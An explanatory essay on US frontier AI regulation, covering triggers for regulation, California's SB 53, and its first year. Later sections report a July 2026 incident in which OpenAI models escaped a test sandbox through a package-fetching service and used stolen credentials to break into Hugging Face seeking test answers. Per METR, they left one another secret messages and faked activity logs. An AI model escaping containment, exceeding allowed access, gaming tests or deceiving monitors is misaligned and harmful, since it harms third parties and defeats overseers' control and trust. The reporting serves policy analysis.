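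In 2024, Ramakrishnan shared the safety advocates' view of what might go wrong and, by the autumn, something like Ball's view that it was too early for detailed rules. Ball had written in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that if AI developed as its most worried observers expected, the amended SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to deal with it, but that public policy should "react to known facts". Ball's views were therefore closer to Ramakrishnan's than to Kokotajlo's, and the paper is a weaker example of agreement across camps than the op-ed. Ball still moved further in the paper than he had in the Time op-ed. He and Ramakrishnan describe their subject as "preemptive risk regulation", which is what he had objected to in the bill.

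### The case against regulating uses

A regulatory statute needs a trigger, the condition that determines whom it applies to. Legislators can base the trigger on a property of the model, on how the model is used, or on a property of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan separate this choice from the duties the law imposes, which could be light or heavy under any trigger.

Their example of a use trigger is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. Legislators in at least a dozen states had proposed the same basic framework. HB 1709 would have required developers, distributors and users of AI to write risk-management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to a job or to services such as banking and health care. It defined decisions broadly enough to include small steps leading to the final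 one. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that an employer who advertises a job on social media lets an algorithm decide who sees it, and might therefore have to write an impact assessment. The employer in their example is a small business, which they acknowledge the bill exempted as a user, but the point holds for larger employers.

Their more important objection is that use rules regulate the wrong people. If a model learns during training to deceive, the customer who later uses it can hardly detect or correct the fault, and may be the one the model deceives. Legislators would also have to guess in advance which uses of a general-purpose system are dangerous. The paperwork would push decisions about AI up to senior management, whereas the researcher Jeffrey Ding has argued that countries gain most from a new technology when many people experiment with it. These objections are stronger against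 a broad statute like HB 1709 than against a narrow ban on a specific abuse, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on use may be warranted.

### Why a training-compute threshold ages badly

SB 1047 used a model trigger, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not fault it for relying on a rough proxy, since laws often do. There was a good case for this proxy. Caputo (2025) explains that scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge body of data, takes resources that regulators can track. Regulators can also roughly predict a model's capabilities from the size of the run, and the burden falls on large companies that can bear it. But Caputo saw increasing evidence that this way of improving models was coming to an end.

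Two changes weakened the link between training compute and capability. First, developers began to do more training after pretraining. When the first compute thresholds appeared, the standard view was that pretraining used about 99 percent of a model's training compute. OpenAI's o1 relied much more on later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. By 2025, industry observers put the share of such later training at 10 to 20 percent and expected it to grow. A developer can therefore make a model considerably more capable with a modest addition to its training compute. Second, o1 uses extra computation for each answer, which does not count toward the training total. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, compared the effect to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, but this claim calls for caution because he was describing his own company's method. Stronger evidence is that o3-mini,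 a small model, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train o3-mini, but the total was probably below 10^26 operations.

Training compute is also hard to define. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, and uses another 10^25 to have an older model write practice problems for the new one. The total is 9.5 × 10^25 without the practice problems and 1.05 × 10^26 with them, so the law applies to the model only if it counts them. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same kind of question about failed runs that engineers restart from a saved copy, and about models that continue learning after release. They also ask whether a new model trained with little compute should count if a covered model discovered the design that reduced the compute needed.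 A legislature could answer each question, but two states might answer differently, and a company could arrange its training to stay just below the threshold.

Over time the same threshold would cover too many models. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that the most powerful models will soon exceed any threshold chosen today, and that ordinary models will later exceed it too. An agency with few technical staff would then have to supervise all of them. It could keep raising the threshold, but the threshold would still be a proxy that predicts danger less and less well.

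A law could instead apply when a model shows a dangerous property, such as a persistent tendency to deceive. But researchers do not yet agree on how to measure such properties. Worse, a company could avoid the law by not looking for them, and the public currently depends on companies to look. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that such a trigger might be reasonable for clearly dangerous capabilities, if legislators drafted it cautiously.

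### The company as the trigger

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is a person or entity that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means work on models trained on broad data and meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people do, or better. This definition excludes a company that builds software only to process insurance claims. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the $1 billion figure as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another number, count only spending on compute, or combine a spending test with a compute test. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems.

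Ball and Ramakrishnan take the idea of regulating companies from finance. A bank's products change quickly, and a lapse in its internal controls can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so American law regulates many banks according to their size and other features. A drug changes little once it is on the market, so regulators approve each drug. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking, because a company keeps changing its systems and attackers keep finding new ways to subvert them.

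Some of the dangers that concern Ball and Ramakrishnan do not come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a training method or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them, and the two could be dangerous together though neither is alone. A July 2026 incident fits this argument. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, communicating through unauthorized channels and working around the developers' safeguards. The incident did not involve a release, and much depended on how the company ran and monitored its tests.

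This argument addresses what duties a law should impose but does not settle what should trigger them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this when they discuss a hybrid rule, under which a company that has trained even one model above 10^26 operations owes duties covering everything risky it does. OpenAI's duties would then cover o1-mini, despite its small size, as long as the company had trained another model above the threshold. They call the hybrid a sensible intermediate step, though it does not solve the problem of counting operations. California's SB 53 later combined a compute threshold with a test of company size, and Ball put a spending threshold in his own draft federal statute.

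### Three firms under three triggers

Three hypothetical firms show how the triggers differ. Lab A spends $6 billion a year on general-purpose AI and sells an assistant built on a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations and $300 million to train. Firm B, which has thirty employees, fine-tunes another company's open model with 10^24 operations to rank job applicants and sells it to large employers. Lab C spends $1.5 billion a year on research, has never released a product, and has not trained a model with more than 4 × 10^25 operations.

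| | Model trigger (SB 1047, final text) | Use trigger (HB 1709) | Company trigger ($1 billion sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | Yes | Yes, where its assistant influences decisions such as hiring or lending | Yes |
| Firm B | No; its fine-tuning is below 3 × 10^25 operations | Yes for its large customers; B itself might be exempt as a small business | No |
| Lab C | No, until it plans a run above 10^26 operations that costs over $100 million | No | Yes |

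The triggers' results differ most for Lab C. It may have the most capable system of the three, if its methods are good enough, and thieves or its own staff could misuse that system even if no customer saw it. Only the company trigger applies to it now. The clause about planned spending would have covered it even in its first year, although a regulator would then have had to rely on the company's budget.

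The company trigger does worse if Firm B instead fine-tunes the open model on data about pathogens. B spends far too little to meet the $1 billion test, and HB 1709 dealt with access to services and jobs. SB 1047 would not have treated B as a developer either, but as Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains, a model fine-tuned below the threshold remained a derivative of the original. If the original was a covered model, its developer would have had to take reasonable care about such modifications. This protection depended on a large company being responsible for the open model.

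### What a covered company would have to do

Ball and Ramakrishnan commit only to the view that "meaningful transparency requirements of some kind seem prudent and warranted", and they list stronger measures without endorsing them. At a minimum, a company would disclose to the public or the government the main features of its riskiest activities, including training, safety tests, internal use of powerful systems and precautions against sabotage by insiders. It would also disclose when a risky capability had plausibly emerged. They cite Ball's op-ed with Kokotajlo as a proposal of this kind.

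Beyond disclosure, a law could require companies to write and follow a risk management plan, appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or hire independent auditors for especially dangerous decisions. The strictest rules would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licenses, constant inspection and security clearances for staff.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's most practical proposal is to have companies report at regular intervals rather than for each new model. A law that requires a report for each new model must define "new", which is difficult when developers constantly fine-tune, combine and extend existing models. In its regular reports, a company would instead disclose whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying, and what tests it had run. Between reports, it would also disclose any major decision likely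 to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm, whatever it called that decision. Anthropic's decision to let its staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely would plausibly have counted, although the op-ed's first measure would have missed it.

The same approach simplifies the model spec. A company would only have to ensure that an up-to-date published spec covered every system it offered to the public, and could write one spec or several. Companies would still have to judge which capabilities count as "major", so the weakness of self-defined thresholds remains.

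### Objections

A company could try to evade a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators are already familiar with this tactic. Bank regulators look for common control, labor law can treat linked firms as one employer, and courts sometimes hold owners liable for a sham company's debts. With so few firms at the frontier, a sudden division would also be conspicuous. This is persuasive, but their sample wording applies to "an individual or entity" and has no rule for combining affiliates' spending, so a legislature that copied it would have to add one.

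It is less clear that a spending threshold will stay useful longer than a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that automated research may find designs that need much less training compute. Such designs could also let a firm reach the frontier for less than $1 billion. If spending on general AI keeps growing, a $1 billion threshold will cover companies well behind the leaders, just as a threshold of 10^26 operations would. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that legislators may have to change the figure, but argue that companies change more slowly than models and that legislators can follow a budget more easily than a training method. That seems right, particularly since spending includes the later training and experiments that a count of pretraining operations misses.

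A large company might also complain that the law burdens its harmless work but not the same work at a smaller rival. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not discuss this directly, but their definition excludes research on specialized systems, and their reporting rule would require nothing for a minor update. They also see exempting small firms as an advantage, because it keeps compliance costs from driving out startups and keeps the few available officials from wasting their attention. A company with a safe general-purpose product would still have to report regularly, which is a modest burden if the law requires only disclosure but a serious one if it requires a license.

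Ball and Ramakrishnan say least about dangerous models outside the frontier. They imagine a world where models well behind the leaders can help many people make biological weapons. If only a few firms made such models, a second company-based regime might work, but they doubt that would last. Strict limits on who may possess or use a model would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They recommend a very large investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defense, but say they have no "very good answer" to the wider question. They argue that rules for the leading companies would still be necessary in that world, even if no longer enough.

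Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, accept that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary. But they call such laws "wholly incomplete" because the companies also exploit unregulated markets in data, cloud computing and search. They want a new federal agency with powers over competition and privacy as well as safety testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan did not claim that their approach would solve those problems, and they said it should not be the only way to regulate AI.

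Their comparison with finance has had more success. By 2026 commentators were proposing a self-regulatory organization for AI like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers. In a version set out in Lawfare, the organization's rules would legally bind every frontier developer, and companies could appeal to a supervising agency and then to federal court. Critics expect such a body to be either captured by the industry or stifling.

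### What they left open

Ball and Ramakrishnan write that the choice of duties depends on how likely severe harm is, how far the United States leads its authoritarian rivals, and whether a given rule would shrink that lead or overwhelm the officials applying it. They say they may disagree with each other on these questions, but do not say who leans which way.

In a footnote, Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a work by each of them for "differing views" on whether frontier regulation should displace tort liability or harness it. Ball's proposal relies on private governance, while Ramakrishnan defends ordinary negligence law. Yet Ramakrishnan's 2026 article also makes a strong case for mandatory disclosure. A company that investigates a danger creates evidence that a plaintiff can use against it, so the threat of a lawsuit can discourage it from investigating. Lawsuits also cannot deter a harm so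 large that paying for it would bankrupt the company. He considers adding extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harms, but doubts that any change to liability would be enough.

He therefore wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate and reduce the risks of their work, and to empower independent parties to check that they do so before anyone is hurt. This goes beyond anything he and Ball endorsed together. But the independent parties could be private firms or government officials, and Ball had told Kokotajlo that he wanted a market of private evaluators.

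## California's expert report and SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Wiener wrote both bills. SB 1047 would have barred some models from release, while SB 53 lets companies decide whether to release a model but requires them to publish their safety plans, report to the state and protect whistleblowers. Much of SB 53's design came from a report that Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047.

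### The working group and its report

Newsom asked three people to lead the work: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had opposed SB 1047. Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had signed a letter supporting the bill, reviewed the group's draft in March 2025, as did Helen Toner, who had looked for common ground between AI safety advocates and ethicists. Reviewers are not responsible for a report's conclusions, but the bill's supporters could object before publication.

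Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025, and took no position on any particular bill. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, and the group responded by broadening what counts as evidence. Medicine can often rely on randomized trials, but AI does not yet have a rigorous science of evaluation, so they thought policymakers should also use historical cases, modeling, simulations and adversarial tests, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. They drew on cases from the early internet, consumer products and energy to conclude that early design choices are hard to undo, and that a government should use an industry's expertise but check its safety claims independently.

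Such cases can show that companies' claims need checking, but not how dangerous AI is. To assess the danger, the group relied partly on the developers' own test results. Senator Scott Wiener's September 2025 press release, *What They Are Saying*, quotes the group as saying that evidence had grown since its March draft about loss of control and about models helping novices with weapons of mass destruction.

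The group recommended that companies disclose more about how they acquire training data, keep models safe and secure, and test them before release, and about the models' effects afterward. They also wanted protection for whistleblowers and legal "safe harbors" for outsiders who test models. Officials would learn about harms in practice through a system for reporting adverse events, and existing agencies could already handle some of those harms. To determine coverage, the group considered thresholds based on computation or number of users. They called thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advised the state to keep the ability to replace both the metric and the cutoff value.

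Each camp got something from this approach. AI safety advocates had argued that the state may act on forecasts before anyone is hurt, and the group agreed that evidence goes beyond observed harm. It also gave priority to rules that produce information, in line with Ball's argument for finding out more before regulating conduct. The group called this combination "trust but verify", and legislators later cut back the verification part most.

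### How SB 53 grew and shrank

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, five months before the report. Its early text kept whistleblower protection and the public computing cluster CalCompute, two parts of SB 1047 that had attracted little opposition. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0.

After the report came out, Wiener announced that he was expanding the bill "into a broader effort to boost transparency", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The July 8 text added provisions for published safety protocols, a report with each release, public assessments of risk from internal use, and incident reports to the attorney general. Encode AI (2025), a co-sponsor formerly called Encode Justice, said these provisions drew on the working group's recommendations.

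On July 16 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that went further. Developers would have to state the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous and disclose when a model had passed them. They would also have to say whether they could shut a model down, though the bill would not require that ability. From 2030, outside auditors would check every year whether a company was following its own protocol. The committee chose that date to give the new auditing industry time to grow. It also limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue, to spare startups. According to the hearing transcript published by CalMatters, Wiener accepted the amendments.

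The text of September 5 then removed or weakened much of this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the changes addressed "opposition concerns", and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed them to lobbying by the tech industry. Governor Newsom mattered too, since Wiener needed his signature. The main differences are these:

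| Provision | Summer 2025 drafts | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable in itself | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it caused death, injury or financial damage | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured |
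| Model deceives its developer to get around controls | Reportable | Reportable only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk | Company must publish its reasoning | No such duty |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for safety incidents |
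| Changes to the definition of who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

One change broadened the definition of a catastrophe. The July draft set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the signed law lowered the first figure to 50. This matters less than it seems, because the September text also narrowed most of the duties that depend on the definition.

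The Senate agreed to the final version on September 13 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The eight votes against suggest that a transparency law was more contentious than a computing cluster, though much less so than SB 1047. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes him as saying elsewhere that it "does a little, not enough".

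### Whom the law covers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in the AI legislation database AGORA, defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording had no rule for counting affiliates, so the statute is harder to evade in this respect.

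SB 53's compute threshold counts operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training run. This answers only one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's objections to compute thresholds. The statute does not mention computation that an older model uses to write practice problems for a new one, so a company could probably leave it out of the count.

The law also does not apply to the hypothetical Lab C, which has no product and no training run above the threshold. If Lab C did train a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would have only the lower tier's duties because it has no revenue. The company with the most capable unreleased system could therefore have fewer duties under the law than one with a popular chatbot.

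### What the law requires

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", the statute's name for a safety framework, and comply with it. The framework must describe:

- which capability thresholds the company uses, and what it does when a model reaches one;
- how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- how it uses outside evaluators and applies national and international standards;
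- how it protects unreleased weights from theft;
- how it handles serious incidents and makes sure that staff follow the framework;
- how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight;
- when it updates the framework, and when it counts a model as substantially changed.

Under SB 53, companies choose their own thresholds, so they can still set them conveniently high. But the law forbids them to ignore those thresholds, which adds the enforcement missing from Ball and Kokotajlo's op-ed. Companies must review their frameworks every year, and may weaken them if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

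SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must list a means of contact, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains this information is enough. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for testing does not count as a release.

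SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes information that is already public in similar form, lawful federal activity, and a fall in a company's share price.

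A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The state keeps these summaries confidential. The word "any" leaves a gap, because a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize. However, its framework must say how it assesses these risks, and it must follow that framework.

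Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report need only include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. Senator Wiener's release gives an example of reportable deception, where a model lies to its developer during routine testing about how well its safety controls work and the lie materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

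The statute forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from what they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The whistleblower provisions protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may give the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague evidence that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The company may not forbid this by contract or retaliate. In court, the employee must show that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing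 evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. Other staff keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking.

Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, so developers in the lower tier have duties but no corresponding fine. Even for the smallest large developer, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. SB 1047's penalties could have reached tens of millions. For most of these companies, a lawsuit and the bad publicity would probably cost more than the fine.

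### The four measures of October 2024

Ball and Kokotajlo had asked for four things, and SB 53 enacted one of them nearly in full.

| Measure in the op-ed | What SB 53 requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice when a developer first observes a major new capability | Test results at release; confidential summaries of internal-use risks | Any public notice before release |
| A published model spec | Intended uses and general restrictions on use | How the model should behave, and whose instructions it should put first |
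| A published safety case, including for unreleased models | Summaries of risk assessments and their results, at release | An argument that the model is safe; anything public about unreleased models |
| Whistleblower protection close to SB 1047's | A ban on gag clauses and retaliation; an anonymous internal channel | Contractors; staff outside safety roles who report a danger that breaks no law |

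Claude Mythos Preview is an example of the first gap. Anthropic's staff used the model for six weeks before the company announced it. SB 53 was in force during that time but required no public report until the model was released to partners. The state might have received a confidential summary in the meantime.

Negotiation weakened the third measure the most. The July text of the bill would have required a company releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk to explain why it was doing so, how it reached the decision and where its assessments fell short. This requirement was close to the loose kind of safety case Kokotajlo had in mind. However, the law improves on the op-ed by setting conditions on redaction, since the op-ed set none.

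SB 53's whistleblower chapter also prohibits companies from firing covered employees for speaking to the government. Ball and Kokotajlo had left unclear whether a company could do so.

These similarities do not show that the op-ed shaped the statute. There is direct evidence of the working group's influence, since the legislature's findings and Wiener's release both credit it by name. Neither mentions Ball or Kokotajlo. A simpler explanation for the overlap is that the op-ed and the statute both took their whistleblower protections from SB 1047 and their other measures partly from the companies' existing practices. Wiener's release presents the bill as putting the companies' voluntary commitments into law. The op-ed may have helped make disclosure respectable among SB 1047's critics, but that is a guess.

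### The companies

Anthropic was the first major developer to back SB 53. In July 2025 it had published its own outline of a transparency law that would apply only to the largest developers, with suggested thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Those companies would publish a safety framework and a system card, and the law would punish false statements about compliance. SB 53 came to include all these duties. The committee's $100 million threshold also matched Anthropic's figure, but this may be a coincidence, since the committee explained its threshold as protection for startups and the two texts appeared within days of each other.

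Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, after the September amendments, and said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047. It would have preferred federal rules but expected AI to advance before Washington agreed on them. The company already published most of what the bill required, so supporting it required little change, and the bill would hold less careful rivals to the same duty.

OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had joined comparable federal or European arrangements. The signed law grants a small part of this request by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. OpenAI welcomed the law as a step toward harmony with federal policy. Some later coverage, such as *OpenAI asks California to strengthen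 SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), says OpenAI opposed SB 53, though its open campaign in 2024 was against SB 1047.

Meta called the signed law a positive step. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was a leading opponent of SB 1047, said the law showed some consideration for startups but objected that it still regulated how companies develop the technology. Most of the recorded opposition came from trade associations. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. The committee warned that some of these groups might not have had time to respond to the last amendments.

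### Why Ball changed sides

Ball left the White House in August 2025 and soon told reporters that Newsom would probably sign the bill; Transformer quoted his odds as roughly 75 percent. In his newsletter that month, he wrote that the drafters had respected technical reality and shown some restraint. His support was qualified because he doubted that the law's disclosures would do much for public trust in AI companies, one of the benefits the working group had hoped for.

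His objections to SB 1047 explain most of the change. He found that bill's phrases "reasonable care" and "materially enabled" too vague. SB 53 has no duty of care, and Wiener stressed in his release that it creates no new liability for harm. SB 53 uses the phrase "materially contribute", which is no clearer, but there the phrase mostly determines what a company must write about. A company that misjudges it might publish an inadequate assessment, whereas under SB 1047 it could have faced damages.

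He had also become more willing to base policy on the prospect of very capable AI, but the bill had changed more than his views. He could support SB 53 without abandoning any of his arguments against SB 1047 except his opposition to compute thresholds, and he had already accepted a hybrid test in his paper with Ramakrishnan.

AI safety advocates gave up far more. Compared with SB 1047, they lost mandatory testing before release, the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the shutdown requirement, the duty of care, and audits. Ball had not asked them to give up audits. He wanted private evaluators, and the July draft would have created a market for them. The audit requirement was removed because of industry opposition, which left the law weaker on verification than a compromise between Ball and the advocates needed to be.

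In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, argued that SB 53 requires companies to obey their own frameworks but gives the state no systematic way to find out whether they do. The group said the state will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text supports this criticism, because it gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a developer or to demand more than the summaries it receives. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) were more hopeful in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* and saw a model for rules that generate evidence, although Singer was not a neutral judge because he was a lead writer of the working group's report.

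### The first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic had already published a framework written to comply with it. The Office of Emergency Services set up its reporting arrangements, and its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes developers' duty to send summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The number of summaries and incident reports received is not publicly known because the law exempts them from public records requests. The first anonymized totals and the attorney general's figures on whistleblowers are due from January 1, 2027.

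At a hearing on August 10, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. Her remark is better evidence of what the state knows than of how companies behave, because a company can publish every required document and legislators may still be unable to judge whether its staff follow them.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites an index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if a model approached certain danger thresholds. SB 53 makes a framework binding only until the company changes it, so a company that openly drops such a promise from its framework and explains why has not broken the law.

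### The attack on Hugging Face

Incident reporting faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. According to KQED, it confined them to an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the test answers and used stolen credentials to get in. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. OpenAI announced the finding on July 21.

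Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told the August 10 hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident clearly do not apply. Tampering with or stealing model weights counts only if someone dies or is injured, and so does loss of control. Harm from a catastrophic risk requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind, deception, applies only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and shows materially increased catastrophic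 risk.

Shortly after the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded from these conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably owed no report. They were unsure whether the deception condition was met, because the models might only have been using every available means to finish the task, and nothing published by then showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the evaluation condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing for hacking skill and had not designed the test to make models deceive it. KQED, however, said that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, since the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to meet was increased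 catastrophic risk, because the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

Later evidence strengthened the case for reporting. In late August the nonprofit METR, which had investigated with OpenAI's permission, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is a very clear case of deceiving a developer's monitoring. The remaining question is whether a cooperative attack by hundreds of agents on another company shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A reasonable official could conclude that it does, because the statute's list of catastrophic conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and this incident involved both. However, the state had given its answer before METR published its findings.

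Wiener's July draft would very probably have covered the attack. It made a loss of control reportable if it caused damage to money or property, and the break-in imposed costs on Hugging Face. It also made deception reportable without any showing that it increased catastrophic risk. The failure here therefore lay more in the September narrowing of the definitions than in disclosure as an approach.

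A report would not have told the state much, however, because the law requires only a short statement and OpenAI's public account was already longer than that. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would still need to know, such as how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier warnings. They recommend basing the rules on whether an event is surprising or reveals a security failure, and adding powers to investigate. They also object to the logic of the present definition, which requires a company to know that a model deceived it before it has to report, though often only an investigation can establish this.

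OpenAI's voluntary disclosure was also limited. Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published Pho's article, reports that METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. Mandatory auditors might not have found the previously unknown flaw that the models exploited, but they could have asked what the company did about the warnings in May.

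### Calls to strengthen the law

OpenAI asked for a stronger law about a month after it learned what its models had done, Fortune (2026) noted. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that get around internal security controls. In the quoted passages, it does not ask for the return of audits or for a wider duty to report, which is the gap the attack had exposed.

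In July, Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. By September, he told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the vetoed bill would have started work on audits and required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. Nobody can test these claims because SB 1047 never took effect, but its audits would have begun in 2026.

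Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". This is only partly true. Every year from January 2027, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This mandate doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to fix that definition on its own initiative. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier draft would have let the attorney general change the coverage definitions directly.

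Attorney General Rob Bonta's investigation of the OpenAI attack is the closest thing to enforcement so far, though public accounts do not link it to SB 53. Even if the attack was not reportable, he would have at least one legal basis for action under the statute. OpenAI's framework must describe how the company manages the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use, and failing to follow that framework is a violation.

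In *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), Ziosi, Singer and colleagues advised California on putting the law into practice. They defended the law's basic approach but wrote that California must build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Ball, by then at OpenAI, had served on the report's advisory group. Cuéllar had moved to Anthropic, and Michael Chen, one of the writers, had moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports.

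## Dean Ball's draft federal statute and the offer to trade preemption for disclosure

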